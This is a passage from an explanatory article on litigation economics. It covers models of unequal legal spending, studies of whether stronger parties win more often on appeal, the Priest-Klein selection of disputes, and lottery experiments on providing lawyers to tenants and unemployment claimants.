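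People do sue in England, so something in this account must be wrong. Osório and Luppi (2019), in *Argumentation Quantity and Quality*, blame the formula. They object that it lets a party with a hopeless case become almost certain to win by making enough effort, when in reality even unlimited effort may not be enough. In their alternative, a fraction a of the plaintiff's arguments and a fraction b of the defendant's are solid, and the opponent can exploit the rest:

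p = [ax + (1 − b)y] / (x + y)

Suppose that 90% of the worker's arguments and 60% of the manufacturer's are solid. She would win 65% of the time with equal costs, 50% with a fourfold cost disadvantage, and at least 40% however large the disadvantage. Under the usual formula with m = 1, the same fourfold disadvantage would cut her chance of winning from 65% to 32%, and a larger one could cut it to nearly zero.

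A limit is realistic, since no amount of spending will persuade a judge that a missing guard was there. But Osório and Luppi's version would also give the worker a 40% chance if her lawyer did nothing, which is hard to reconcile with her burden of proof. England's rule that the loser repays only reasonable costs could also explain the English evidence, because it limits how much each side gains by spending more.

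### Are true claims cheaper to prove?

The adversarial system looks safer if true claims take less work to prove than false ones, as Katz suggested one might expect. For example, suppose the guard on the press would fail 80% of the tests an engineer could run. The worker's engineer would then need 1.25 tests, on average, to get a helpful result, while the manufacturer's engineer would need five. False testimony also has to fit documents and witnesses that the liar may not control.

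In this example, θ already includes the lower cost of true evidence. If her engineer runs x tests and the manufacturer's runs y, and each side presents only the results that help it, she presents 0.8x results and the manufacturer presents 0.2y. Her share of the results presented is 0.8x / (0.8x + 0.2y), which equals her chance of winning when m = 1 and θ = 0.8. Adding a separate discount for telling the truth may therefore count the same advantage twice.

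But suppose there is a further saving, and being right halves the worker's cost of effort. Her cost disadvantage then falls from fourfold to twofold, and her chance of winning rises from 50% to 67% at m = 1 and from 67% to 74% at m = 0.5. If the saving were more than fourfold, she would have the lower costs, and a higher m would help her. Higher decisiveness therefore makes the side that is right less likely to win only when the side that is wrong can do more persuasive work.

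The saving may not be large in litigation. The worker probably has to pay a lawyer to get the best evidence out of the manufacturer's files. The manufacturer only needs to raise a doubt, which often costs less than resolving one. Katz also pointed out that stronger merits can make legal work either more or less valuable. If the law changed so that an injured person no longer had to prove carelessness, her case would improve, but the issues might become so simple that further work by her lawyer would achieve little.

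Results and legal bills cannot show how large the saving is, because better merits and cheaper evidence raise the worker's odds in the same way, and both sides spend the same amount either way if the stakes are equal. The saving is most plausible where both sides can examine the same evidence, such as the press itself, and least plausible where one side controls the evidence.

### Can a judge allow for unequal effort?

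So far the judge has responded to the evidence without considering how hard each side worked to find it. A judge who expected the manufacturer to put in four times the worker's effort could correct for this. At m = 1, she would multiply the worker's odds by four, which would bring the worker's chance of winning back to 80% and reduce each side's spending from $20,000 to $12,800. Both sides would still have to spend, because her correction would be based on the effort she expected, and a party that put in less would reduce its chance of winning.

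Judges rarely know enough to make this correction well. They see the briefs and the witnesses but usually not the bills, and two sides with equal bills may have put in unequal effort. If the judge made the same correction when the two sides' costs were equal, the worker would win 94% of the time. The judge would also have to give the same test result more weight when the worker presented it, which many people would call bias.

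Katz cites an argument by Rubinfeld and Sappington that a sophisticated judge who lacks information might treat a party's spending as a sign of what it privately knows about the merits. A worker who could not afford much evidence would then look to the judge like someone who had little evidence to find.

### Why does the weaker side never quit?

When m is at most 1, the worker always gains by fighting, however great her disadvantage. After costs, her claim is worth pV₁ × [1 − m(1 − p)], which is always more than zero. A party that makes no effort is certain to lose, so her first few hours of work are very valuable, and she can stop spending whenever she likes. Katz notes that fixed costs keep many small grievances and long shots out of court, but his model does not fully cover those costs.

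The order in which the parties act can also matter. Katz found that the favourite spends more when the underdog does, because the case has become closer, but that the underdog cuts back when the favourite spends more. This contradicts lawyers' frequent claim that spending always provokes the other side to spend more. The favourite could therefore gain by committing itself early, and Katz suggests that a party able to keep a lawyer on retainer would have an advantage in doing so. *In Litigation* (Zhou, 2007) finds that the order of moves can either increase or reduce the effect of unequal costs, and that moderate inequality may even improve access to justice.

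If m is above 1, the weaker side may quit. *Rent-Seeking and Litigation* (Carbonara, Parisi and von Wangenheim, 2015) shows that under the American rule both sides will fight only if neither case is too weak. At m = 1.5, each side needs at least a one-in-three chance of winning. If one side's chance is lower, the paper assumes that the other side can move first and spend just enough to make any reply unprofitable. The worker with the θ of 0.8 and the fourfold cost disadvantage would have exactly a one-in-three chance at m = 1.5, and her claim would be worth nothing after costs. With any greater disadvantage, she would drop it. At a lower m, a fixed cost, such as the fee for an expert's report, could also make her drop it.

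## Do stronger parties win more often in court?

The contest model implies that a party with lower costs or more at stake will win more often than the merits alone would justify. Researchers can't observe the merits directly, so they have mostly counted who wins and checked whether the winners tend to be the kinds of party Galanter expected to win.

Stronger parties do win more often in American trial courts. *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time?* (Songer, Sheehan and Haire, 1999) reports that governments have won more often than businesses and other organisations, and organisations more often than individuals. It takes this ranking from two early studies, one of two counties in Georgia and the other by Craig Wanner, whose figures Galanter used to show who sues whom. But win rates in trial courts are weak evidence for Galanter's argument, because many suits by businesses are claims for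 unpaid debts or rent, and many of the defendants never respond. A lender with a signed contract and a record of missed payments would probably beat an equally rich opponent too.

Most later studies therefore look at appeals. By then both sides have usually fought the case at least once, and the judges publish opinions that show who the parties were and who won.

### Sorting the parties

Court opinions rarely include a party's wealth or how often it has been to court, so researchers infer party capability from the type of party. Party capability means the resources and experience a party brings to a case. In *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?*, Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues (1987) ranked individuals lowest, then businesses with a single proprietor, then companies. They assumed that a state or large city was stronger than any business, and that a company was stronger than a small town. Later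 studies mostly use simpler versions of this ranking.

Some of the classifications are bound to be wrong. A tenant may be richer than her landlord. Wheeler and colleagues counted a person sued over a car accident as an individual, even though an insurer may have been running the defence. Songer and colleagues classified a named person by his role in the case, so a police chief sued over the torture of a prisoner counted as a local government, while a chief executive appealing a conviction for evading his own taxes counted as an individual. Such mistakes probably make the differences between types of party look smaller than they are.

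Songer and colleagues checked whether party type was a reasonable guide to experience. In 30 cases from 1988 that involved an individual, none of the individuals had appeared in a federal court of appeals in the previous five years, while 24 of 50 businesses had. A business in these studies is therefore about as likely as not to be new to the court, though it may have plenty of experience in trial courts. Epp thinks it is justified to use individuals and organisations as stand-ins for one-shotters and repeat players. But organisations tend to have both more money and more experience than individuals, so comparing types cannot show which of the two helped them.

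The studies also define winning narrowly. They count a reversal as a win for the party that appealed, however broad or narrow the rule the judges announce. A company that appeals only to delay paying counts as a loser if the court rejects its appeal, even if the delay was worth more than its lawyers cost. Grossman and colleagues add that a party may win something in court that it could have had without suing. Researchers tend to leave out decisions that partly favour each side. *Splitting the Difference* (2007), a study of such decisions in the federal courts of appeals, suggests they are more likely when both parties have the resources to make credible arguments.

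Win rates therefore test only part of Galanter's theory. They leave out disputes that never reach court because a contract discourages people from suing, and cases that a repeat player settles to avoid a bad precedent. The remaining disputes are not a random sample, so their win rates can understate or overstate a repeat player's advantage.

### Net advantage

Appeal courts usually uphold the decision below. Wheeler and colleagues found that the state supreme courts they studied did so in about 60 percent of cases, and Songer and colleagues found that the federal courts of appeals in their data did so in 72 percent. A party that mostly defends appeals will therefore win most of its cases even if it is no better at litigating than its opponents.

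Suppose insurers and injured people face each other in 100 appeals. The injured people bring 80 of them and win 24, while the insurers bring 20 and win 6. Each side wins 30 percent of the appeals it brings, but the insurers win 62 of the 100 cases because they successfully defend 56. To remove this effect, Wheeler and colleagues calculated net advantage, which is a party's success rate when it appeals minus its opponents' success rate when they appeal against it:

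Net advantage of the insurers = 30% − 30% = 0

If the insurers had won 8 of their 20 appeals, their success rate would have been 40 percent and their net advantage 10 points. They would have won 64 of the 100 cases, only two more than before. A net advantage of 10 points means that if both sides brought the same number of appeals, the insurers would win 55 percent of all appeals and the injured people 45 percent. The 55 percent is the average of the insurers' success rates in their own appeals (40 percent) and in the injured people's appeals (70 percent).

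A party's net advantage also depends on whom it faces. Individuals who mostly litigate against the federal government will have a low net advantage even if they do well against businesses. The most informative figures therefore compare two types of party in cases against each other.

### Three sets of American appeals

Wheeler and colleagues drew 5,904 cases from sixteen state supreme courts, taking about eighteen from each court every fifth year from 1870 to 1970. *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* (Farole 1999) examined 1,981 cases that five of the same courts decided in 1975, 1980, 1985 and 1990. Songer and colleagues randomly sampled published decisions from all the federal courts of appeals for every year from 1925 to 1988. These courts sit between the federal trial courts and the Supreme Court.

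| Study | Business over individuals | Government over individuals | Government over business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeler and colleagues, state courts, 1870–1970 | 1.8 points | 8.4 | 6.9 |
| Farole, state courts, 1975–1990 | 2.4 | State 33.1, local 14.4 | State 24.4, local 11.9 |
| Songer and colleagues, federal courts, 1925–1988 | 6.3 | Federal 34.5, state and local 19.5 | Federal 21.9, state and local 21.2 |

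In the first row, business means companies, excluding sole proprietors, and government means states and large cities. Farole's figures for governments against individuals cover only civil cases. He reports a 3.2-point advantage for business over individuals, but the success rates he gives, 47.3 and 44.9 percent, differ by 2.4 points.

Wheeler and colleagues found that, across all their pairings, the stronger party won 42.0 percent of its appeals and the weaker party won 36.8 percent, a net advantage of 5.2 points. If both sides had appealed equally often, the stronger party would have won about 53 percent of the time. This advantage is small given how unequal some of the parties must have been, though chance is unlikely to explain it. The stronger party's net advantage was 20.6 points in Farole's cases. The difference between the two studies comes almost entirely from cases involving governments,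 since businesses did only slightly better than individuals in both.

An earlier study of federal appeals (Songer and Sheehan 1992) found even larger differences. It covered three of the twelve regional courts in 1986 and found that governments won about four times as often as individuals. Unlike the later study, it included unpublished decisions, which courts tend to use for routine appeals. Many routine appeals are probably weak ones brought by individuals, so counting only published decisions may understate how often individuals lose.

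### Businesses against individuals

There is little evidence that businesses have an advantage over individuals. Wheeler and colleagues found a net advantage of 3 points for businesses of all sizes in disputes over matters such as property, contracts, debts and injuries. A difference that small could easily arise by chance, even with more than 1,300 appeals. The 2.4-point advantage Farole found could also be due to chance. In his civil cases, businesses won 45.2 percent of the appeals they brought against all opponents, and individuals won 45.1 percent.

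Larger businesses seem to do better. Wheeler and colleagues looked separately at railroads, banks, manufacturers and insurers, which they expected to be richer and more experienced than other businesses. These four groups together had a net advantage of 5.2 points over individuals and 13.3 over other businesses. Farole added airlines and oil companies and found advantages of 11.6 points over individuals and 29.5 over small businesses, though the small-business figure comes from only 37 cases.

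Oddly, big companies did better against small businesses than against individuals, who were assumed to be weaker. Wheeler and colleagues suggest that judges may have had some sympathy for individuals. Another possibility is that many of the individuals were stronger than assumed. Some had the support of insurers, and an injured person whose lawyer takes a share of the winnings may have better representation than a shopkeeper who pays by the hour.

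The advantage was larger when Wheeler and colleagues could identify the parties by their relationship to each other.

| Stronger party | Weaker party | Stronger party's success when it appealed | Weaker party's success when it appealed | Net advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Tenant | 51.1% | 31.9% | 19.2 points |
| Employer | Employee | 50.0% | 37.8% | 12.2 |
| Creditor | Debtor | 45.4% | 36.0% | 9.4 |
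| Employer | Worker hurt in an accident | 38.8% | 31.2% | 7.6 |

Wheeler and colleagues take this as a sign that better measures of strength would reveal a larger advantage. But these relationships also differ in the law that applies to them, which seems to matter in workplace accident cases. Employers had a net advantage of 12.7 points in the older lawsuits, in which an injured worker had to sue for damages, and 2.4 points in cases under workers' compensation. The old rules favoured employers, and legislators introduced workers' compensation partly to correct that. Since both systems involved the same types of parties, much of the employers' advantage in the older lawsuits may have come from the rules rather than from skill in court. Employers may have helped to get those rules, as Galanter's theory would suggest.

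The advantage of stronger private parties in state supreme courts also shrank, from 6.3 points in 1870–1900 to 1.8 points in 1940–70. Where the parties were most unequal, it fell from 18.1 points to 3.2, but those figures come from about a hundred cases or fewer in each period. The law was becoming more favorable to workers, debtors and consumers over the same years, which may have offset some of the stronger parties' other advantages.

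### Why governments win

Governments do much better than businesses in most of these studies, and several possible reasons have little to do with experience or money. One is that many of their opponents are convicted criminals, who have a strong incentive to appeal even when their case is weak and often do not pay for their lawyer. This accounts for part of the federal government's success. In Songer and colleagues' data, its net advantage over individuals was 43.2 points in criminal cases, but still 26.7 points in civil ones. State and local governments had a net advantage of 34.3 points in criminal cases and 11.1 in civil ones.

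The political scientist Herbert Kritzer argued in 2003, in a passage that *Splitting the Difference* quotes, that government has two advantages no other party has. It makes the rules that the courts enforce, and the courts belong to it. A government can use sovereign immunity to block many suits against itself, limit the damages it pays, and restrict the legal fees available to people who sue it. Judges are part of the government, so they may feel some loyalty to it or hesitate to overrule it. Grossman and colleagues, one of whom was Kritzer, had already proposed that Galanter's scheme should treat governments as more than another kind of repeat player.

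If Kritzer is right, the success of governments is weak evidence of how much resources and experience help other parties. Wheeler and colleagues doubted explanations like his because small towns and counties did poorly, with a net advantage of −1.6 points across all their opponents. They reasoned that if the law or the judges favoured government in general, small governments should have benefited too, so the larger ones probably won through greater legal skill. This is not a strong objection to Kritzer, because a small town does not write the state's laws and the state supreme court is not part of its government, so his argument does not imply that it should have much of an advantage.

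Federal courts are a better place to test whether governments' advantage comes from making the rules, because state and local governments do not control those courts or most of their rules. They still had a net advantage of 21.2 points over businesses there, about the same as the federal government's. Making the rules therefore cannot fully explain governments' advantage, though federal judges may defer to public officials of every kind.

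Governments also seem to choose their appeals well. In Farole's civil cases, state governments won 80.7 percent of the appeals they brought against individuals. Individuals who appealed against a state won 47.6 percent, slightly more than when they appealed against another individual. They should have done worse if judges were generally reluctant to rule against the state, unless their cases were unusually strong. The pattern is similar but weaker in the federal courts of appeals, where the federal government won 51.3 percent of its own appeals, compared with about 30 percent for appellants as a whole. Its opponents won 25.7 percent of theirs, only a few points below average.

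Songer and colleagues, like Farole, interpret this as a sign that experienced parties are better at judging which cases are worth appealing. Another possible explanation is that juries and trial judges sympathise with individuals who sue the state, and appeal judges then enforce the legal protections the state has given itself. That would also produce a high success rate when the state appeals, and it would support Kritzer.

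Deference to agencies probably also helped the government in the federal courts. Songer and colleagues note that judges reviewing federal officials' decisions had to give considerable weight to the officials' expertise. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes, so comparing appeals from before and after that decision might show how much of the government's advantage came from deference.

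Government lawyers may also have become more professional. In Wheeler and colleagues' sample, governments won 49 percent of their civil cases in the late nineteenth century, 64 percent in the early twentieth and 67 percent by 1940–70. But these are raw win rates, so they also rise when courts uphold more decisions or when more people appeal against the government. Courts upheld the decision in 55 percent of all cases in 1870–1900 and 62 percent in 1905–35. Farole suggests that state attorneys general kept improving after 1970, which could help explain why his figures for governments are so much higher. Another reason is that Wheeler and colleagues combined states with large cities, while Farole counted states separately.

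### Judges' politics

Stronger parties might also win because judges agree with them. Conservative judges, for example, might favour businesses even if the businesses' lawyers were no better than anyone else's. Wheeler and colleagues had no data on individual judges' views, but Songer and colleagues tested this explanation, as did Farole.

They first classified each lower decision as liberal or conservative. Liberal decisions included those favoring an injured person, a worker over an employer, or a government regulating a business. They then recorded whether Democrats or Republicans held the majority on the court hearing the appeal. Democrats would presumably be more willing to reverse conservative decisions, and Republicans more willing to reverse liberal ones.

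Judges' politics did affect the outcome of appeals. In the federal courts, the odds that an appeal would succeed were about 1.6 times as high when the panel's majority could be expected to dislike the lower court's decision. In Farole's state courts, such a majority raised the estimated chance of success from 38 to 52 percent. But the type of party still mattered after the researchers allowed for this. Songer and colleagues ranked parties on a four-step scale, from individuals through businesses and state or local governments to the federal government. Each step up multiplied an appellant's odds by 1.39, so the federal government's odds were about 2.7 times an individual's. Farole estimated that an otherwise similar appeal would succeed 40 percent of the time for an individual and 62 percent for a state government.

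These tests are weaker evidence about businesses than about governments. Both models assume that each step up the scale has the same effect, so governments' success could account for most of the apparent effect of moving from an individual to a business. Party labels also cannot reveal a preference that Democratic and Republican judges share. If judges of both parties trust public officials, the effect of that trust will appear in the models as the government's strength as a litigant.

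Between 1925 and 1988, Franklin Roosevelt's appointees replaced a conservative majority on the federal courts, which later moved back towards conservatism. Federal and state governments nevertheless had a positive net advantage in all five of the periods that Songer and colleagues compared. Businesses' results against individuals varied much more, from a net advantage of 33.6 points in 1937–45 to a net disadvantage of 6.4 points in 1961–69. The later figure fits the liberal politics and new civil rights laws of the 1960s, but the earlier one is the opposite of what one would expect from judges chosen for their sympathy with the underdog. Chance may explain some of the variation, because the researchers required only ten appeals by each side to report a figure.

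Results also vary with the court's setting, which a national average hides. Brace and Hall (2001), in *"Haves" Versus "Have Nots" in State Supreme Courts*, searched all 6,750 cases that state supreme courts decided in 1996 for civil disputes between parties of unequal power. They found that a court's context strongly affected both the share of its docket these disputes took up and how well the weaker parties did.

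### The US Supreme Court and courts abroad

In the US Supreme Court, the justices' ideology seems to matter more than the parties' resources or experience. *Ideology, Status, and The Differential Success of Direct Parties* (Sheehan, Mishler and Songer, 1992) compared the success of ten kinds of party in the Court's decisions from 1953 to 1988. It found large differences, but parties with more resources or experience did not consistently do better. Poor individuals, for example, had a net advantage over state governments, and members of minorities did better than businesses when the two met. The poor did better under liberal majorities, and businesses did better under conservative ones.

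Songer and colleagues think this is because the Supreme Court chooses its own cases and mostly takes hard ones, in which the law leaves judges more room to follow their own views. The courts of appeals have to accept every appeal within their jurisdiction. Many of those appeals are routine, and busy judges may rely more on the parties to identify issues and arguments, which should favour the side with better lawyers.

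Songer and colleagues also collected results from other countries. Each score below is a party's net advantage against all its opponents, so it is less precise than the direct comparisons above.

| Party | US Supreme Court, 1953–88 | Supreme Court of Canada, 1949–92 | Philippine Supreme Court, 1961–86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National government | +35.9 | +20.4 | −10.8 (all levels of government) |
| Big business | −19.3 | +15.0 | Not reported |
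| Other business | −11.9 | −5.9 | −9.1 |
| Individuals | −17.4 | −9.6 | +13.7 |

The Canadian figures, from a 1993 study by Peter McCormick, match Galanter's expectations more closely than the American ones. Big businesses did far better than other businesses and individuals, and nearly as well as the federal government. In the English Court of Appeal, Burton Atkins found in 1991 that governments had a 25-point advantage over companies, and companies had a 14-point advantage over individuals. Results from Australia's High Court look more like those from the US Supreme Court. According to *Splitting the Difference*, a 2000 study by Smyth found little general support there for the idea that stronger parties win more often, although the federal government did have an advantage.

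The Philippines is the clearest exception, because individuals did better there than businesses or governments. Stacia Haynie, who reported this in 1994, suggested that courts in developing countries may favour the poor to win public acceptance. That may be true of the Philippines, but it does not seem to hold for developing countries in general. A 2005 study by Haynie and colleagues found that governments had a consistent advantage in the highest appeal courts of nine countries, including India, Tanzania and Zambia.

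## Do resources cause the difference in outcomes?

Win rates alone cannot show whether money and experience help a party in court, because the cases that reach a judgment are not a random sample of disputes. Some researchers have therefore used a lottery to decide who is offered a lawyer, then compared the outcomes of people who received an offer with those of people who did not.

### Why close cases go to trial

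*The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) gives the best-known account of which cases go to trial. Applied to the metal press, its model ranks every possible claim against the manufacturer by how careless the manufacturer had been. A court would find for the worker if the carelessness exceeded a certain level. Both sides know that level, but each can only estimate how careless the manufacturer was in the worker's case. Their errors are independent and follow a bell-shaped distribution. Each side knows how large such errors tend to be, so it can turn its estimate into a chance that the worker will win.

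Klerman and Lee give an example in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*. Suppose the worker's estimate puts her claim exactly at the dividing point, and the manufacturer's puts it one standard deviation (a common measure of the size of errors) lower. She thinks she has a 50 percent chance of winning, and the manufacturer thinks she has a 16 percent chance. Now suppose the claim is much weaker, so her estimate is two standard deviations below the dividing point and the manufacturer's is three. They disagree just as much about the facts, but she now puts her chance at about 2 percent and the manufacturer puts it at 0.1 percent.

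Only the first disagreement is large enough to cause a trial. If the claim is worth $80,000 and a trial would cost each side $10,000 more than settling, the worker with the close case will refuse anything below $30,000, which is half the claim minus the $10,000 she would save by settling. The manufacturer expects to lose $12,800 on average and would also save $10,000 by settling, so it will pay at most $22,800, and they cannot agree. The worker with the weak case would spend far more on a trial than she could expect to win, so she will drop the claim or take a small sum.

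In general, the parties go to trial if

P₁ − P₂ > (C − S) / J

Here P₁ is the worker's estimate of her chance of winning, P₂ is the manufacturer's estimate of that chance, C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, S is their combined cost of settling, and J is the value of the claim. In the example the right-hand side is 25 percent. The estimates differ by 34 points in the close case and 2 points in the weak one. Under the rule, the two sides always settle if some sum would suit them both, an assumption Klerman and Lee consider far from obvious.

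Very strong claims settle too, for close to their full value. The claims that go to trial are just above or just below the dividing point, so plaintiffs win roughly half of them. As the two sides' estimates become more accurate, the plaintiffs' win rate at trial approaches 50 percent, if both sides have the same amount at stake.

### How an advantage can disappear

Suppose an insurer hires better lawyers, so an injured person now needs a stronger claim to win. Both sides know that the dividing point between winning and losing claims has moved. Cases near the old point are no longer close, so they settle, and cases near the new point go to trial instead. The table uses invented figures.

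| Out of 1,000 claims | Equal lawyers | Insurer has better lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Clear wins, which the insurer settles for nearly full value | 450 | 250 |
| Close cases, which go to trial | 100 | 100 |
| Clear losses, which the claimants drop or settle for little | 450 | 650 |
| Claimants' win rate at trial | 50% | 50% |
| Claimants' win rate if every claim went to trial | 50% | 30% |

The insurer's lawyers have deprived 200 people of a good settlement, but a researcher who counted verdicts would conclude that the two sides were evenly matched. The advantage would affect trial results only if claimants failed to notice it and kept bringing cases they could no longer win. Businesses might therefore have a real advantage over individuals even though the two have similar results in state supreme courts. However, Priest and Klein's model covers trials, not the further choices that lead to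 an appeal.

Unequal stakes can produce the opposite mistake. In the close case above, the worker demands at least $30,000, and the manufacturer prefers a trial if it thinks her chance of winning is below 25 percent. If losing would cost it $160,000, because other injured workers would then sue, it prefers a trial only if it thinks her chance is below 12.5 percent. It therefore settles more cases and tries only those it is most confident of winning. A repeat player that worries about precedents or its reputation could win most of its trials even if its lawyers were no better than anyone else's.

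Private information can have a similar effect. The manufacturer has read its own test reports, which the worker has not seen. It accepts her demand if the reports are damning and goes to trial if they are reassuring, so it wins a larger share of trials than it would if every case were tried. Most economists now use models of this kind, in which win rates do not generally tend towards 50 percent. Klerman and Lee cite a proof by Steven Shavell that any win rate is possible, depending on the mix of disputes.

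### How strong is the selection?

The best evidence that selection matters comes from studies that compare settled cases with tried ones. Studdert and Mello asked experts to review the files of medical malpractice claims and judge whether a medical error had occurred. Klerman and Lee report that 10 percent of the claims that involved an error went to trial, compared with 23 percent of those without one. Doctors and their insurers mostly settled the good claims, so their success at trial is weak evidence of how they would have done if every claim had gone to trial.

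The strength of selection varies. Klerman and Lee, working with Eric Helland, found almost none in New York City injury cases. They compared settlement amounts from confidential records with trial awards, counting a loss as zero, and the two had nearly the same average and distribution.

The prediction of 50 percent has done less well, as most studies find a different win rate. It works best where trials are rare. Waldfogel (1995), in *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory*, found that where only about a tenth of cases were tried, plaintiffs won close to half of the trials, and that win rates varied widely where trials were more common. Priest and Klein thought that American courts were near the limit at which the prediction holds exactly, because only 1 percent of cases reached trial and they assumed that the rest settled. But Klerman and Lee put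 the settlement rate at about two-thirds.

A change in win rates can still reveal a change in the cases or the law. John Donohue and Peter Siegelman expected people to bring weaker discrimination claims during recessions, because those who lose a job then have more trouble finding another. If selection had been complete, the win rate would have stayed the same, but it fell. But a difference in win rates between two types of party is much weaker evidence that one has better lawyers, because the types may also differ in their stakes, information and willingness to sue.

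*The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis* (1997) assumes that individuals vary more than companies in how burdensome they find litigation, so some individuals will press on with weak cases that almost no company would pursue. In more than 200,000 federal civil cases, individual plaintiffs were more likely than companies to reach trial and less likely to win. So individuals could do worse than companies in court even if both had equally good lawyers.

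### How settlements shape the law

Selection can also change the law that judges apply in later cases. In *The Rule of Law and the Litigation Process*, Catherine Albiston (1999) studied judicial opinions on the Family and Medical Leave Act, a federal statute that lets many workers take unpaid leave to look after a baby or a sick relative, or when they are seriously ill themselves. Albiston argues that employers, as repeat players, settled the cases they were likely to lose and litigated the ones they were likely to win.

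A worker with a strong claim could use the statute to get her job back or some money, but her settlement left no opinion for later judges to read. The opinions judges did write came disproportionately from weaker claims, and the early ones could influence how other judges interpreted the statute. Albiston calls this "The Paradox of Losing by Winning" in her subtitle. In her later book, *Institutional Inequality and the Mobilization of the Family and Medical Leave Act*, she was concerned about the loss of the cases most likely to lead to broad interpretations of workers' rights.

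Judicial opinions cannot show directly how strong the settled claims were, so Albiston's argument depends partly on employers' incentives. But her account closely resembles Macaulay's findings about car manufacturers and their dealers, which involved a different industry and statute. If Albiston is right, a worker may now lose because earlier settlements left unfavourable precedents, even if both sides have equally good lawyers. Selection would then be one source of repeat players' advantage, as well as an obstacle to measuring it.

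### Lawyers by lottery

Selection can also distort comparisons between people with and without lawyers. Lawyers may prefer clients with promising cases, and determined people may look harder for a lawyer. *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (Greiner and Pattanayak, 2012) reviewed dozens of such comparisons in American civil cases and found almost none of them trustworthy. It accepted the results of only two earlier studies without reservation, both of which had offered lawyers to people at random. Legal aid offices often have more applicants than they can help, so a lottery is a reasonable way to choose among them. It also ensures that the two groups' cases differ in strength only by chance.

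One of the two was an experiment in Manhattan's Housing Court in 1993–94. Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues (2001), in *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants*, studied tenants whose landlords were trying to evict them for unpaid rent. Nearly all landlords in the city's housing court had lawyers at the time, and few tenants did. A paralegal approached people waiting in line at the clerk's office, and a legal aid lawyer checked that they were poor enough to qualify and could benefit from representation. The lawyer then opened a sealed envelope that showed whether the tenant would get help. The study had 268 tenants, 134 in each group. The same three judges heard both groups' cases without knowing who was in the study.

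Judges entered judgments against 32 percent of the tenants offered help and 52 percent of the others. Seron and colleagues report that the difference was highly significant. Given the group sizes, a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about 8 to 32 percentage points. Tenants offered help were also less likely to miss their hearings, and more of them obtained repairs or a rent reduction. Their cases took longer, averaging 111 days instead of 82, but fewer led to further motions after judgment, such as requests to undo a harsh settlement.

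These figures probably understate what a lawyer achieved, because only 56 percent of the first group got one, while 4 percent of the other group found one on their own. The project had at first planned to give simpler cases only advice or a paralegal's help, but it dropped that plan partway through. Dividing the 20-point difference in judgments by the 52-point difference in representation suggests that a lawyer reduced the chance of a judgment by about 38 points. But some of that reduction may have come from the advice that other tenants received. The article's abstract gives a smaller difference, with judgments against 22 percent of tenants who had a lawyer and 51 percent of those who did not.

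### Unemployment appeals

Greiner and Pattanayak ran their own experiment with the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, an office run by law students and supervised by experienced lawyers. The participants were people in the Boston area whose claims for unemployment benefits were in dispute. The state calls the hearing for such a dispute an appeal, but it is a short trial before an administrative law judge, who hears cases for a government agency. Between 2008 and 2010, the students offered representation to 78 of 207 claimants, chosen by lottery, and referred the other 129 to other legal aid offices.

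The claimants with an offer won 76 percent of the time and the others 72 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 6 percentage points to a gain of 16. Greiner and Pattanayak put more trust in an estimate that also adjusts for differences between the claimants, which lowers the upper end to 9 points. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is possible.

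The offer also delayed the decision by about two weeks, and the evidence for this delay was clear. Roughly a third of the office's clients had wrongly been refused benefits by the state and would eventually win. The delay probably left them without an income for longer. Greiner and Pattanayak concluded that, in purely financial terms, the clients might have been better off without the offer.

A lawyer on one side can also affect what the other side does. The students sometimes had the claimant ask the employer for her personnel file herself, because a letter from the students might remind the employer of the hearing and prompt it to bring a lawyer. An experiment like this measures the effect of legal help including any response from the opponent.

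### Evictions in Massachusetts and Memphis

Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy then ran two experiments with tenants facing eviction in Massachusetts, reported in 2012 and 2013. Both compared full representation with more limited help. In the first experiment, in a District Court, nearly all the tenants had already received help with answering the landlord's claim and requesting discovery. A lottery then decided who would also get a lawyer for the whole case. According to LegalAidResearch, a website that summarises studies of legal aid, the tenants who got a lawyer had better results, and the court's workload did not increase.

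The second experiment took place in a specialised Housing Court, where tenants who lost the lottery could still get help from a "lawyer for the day" at their hearing. Lottery winners and losers were equally likely to keep the right to stay in their homes, according to the research centre J-PAL.

Each of these experiments involved fewer than 200 cases. If 200 tenants were split evenly into two groups and about half kept their homes, the confidence interval for the difference between the groups would extend about 14 points in each direction. The Housing Court result therefore does not rule out a worthwhile benefit, and it provides no evidence about tenants who have no help at all.

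A more recent and much larger experiment in Memphis compared full representation with almost no help. *Legal Assistance for Evictions* (Caspi and Rafkin, 2024), a preliminary paper, covers 307 tenants who were offered a lawyer and 833 who were not. In eviction cases in the surrounding county, 91 percent of landlords had a lawyer, compared with 5 percent of tenants. Among tenants without an offer, 61 percent had an eviction judgment against them within 180 days. Caspi and Rafkin estimate that having a lawyer reduced this by 22.5 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 13 to 32 points. It also cut the average amount that tenants owed under a judgment from $2,311 to about $1,100.

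Most of this effect seems to have depended on a pandemic-era fund that paid tenants' overdue rent. Landlords received the full amount owed if they dropped the eviction, according to *Right to Counsel A Memphis Pilot Program Report* (2025). The legal programme turned away 327 applicants whom the fund had already approved, so the lawyers were mostly helping people who had not yet secured the money. Caspi and Rafkin found that a lawyer raised a tenant's chance of getting the money by about 24 percentage points.

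After the fund closed, lawyers could still delay evictions, but the estimated reduction in judgments after 180 days was only 8 points. The confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 22 points to an increase of about 6. The lottery did not determine when the fund closed, so something else could have changed at the same time. Caspi and Rafkin looked for other changes and found none that would explain the smaller reduction.

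The money would probably not have been enough without the lawyers. Caspi and Rafkin cite two studies in which rental aid alone did little to prevent evictions. In a 2026 interview for Proof Over Precedent's *How Lawyers and Rental Assistance Impact Eviction Cases*, one of them recalled that the thinking behind the programme was that cash might not work "without somebody to shepherd the money to the landlord".

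Caspi and Rafkin also surveyed tenants about what happened outside court. They found no clear effect of lawyers on whether tenants tried to bargain with their landlords, paid them or moved out. But only 39 percent of the tenants they contacted replied, and tenants with a judgment against them replied at a different rate from the others.

### New York's right to counsel

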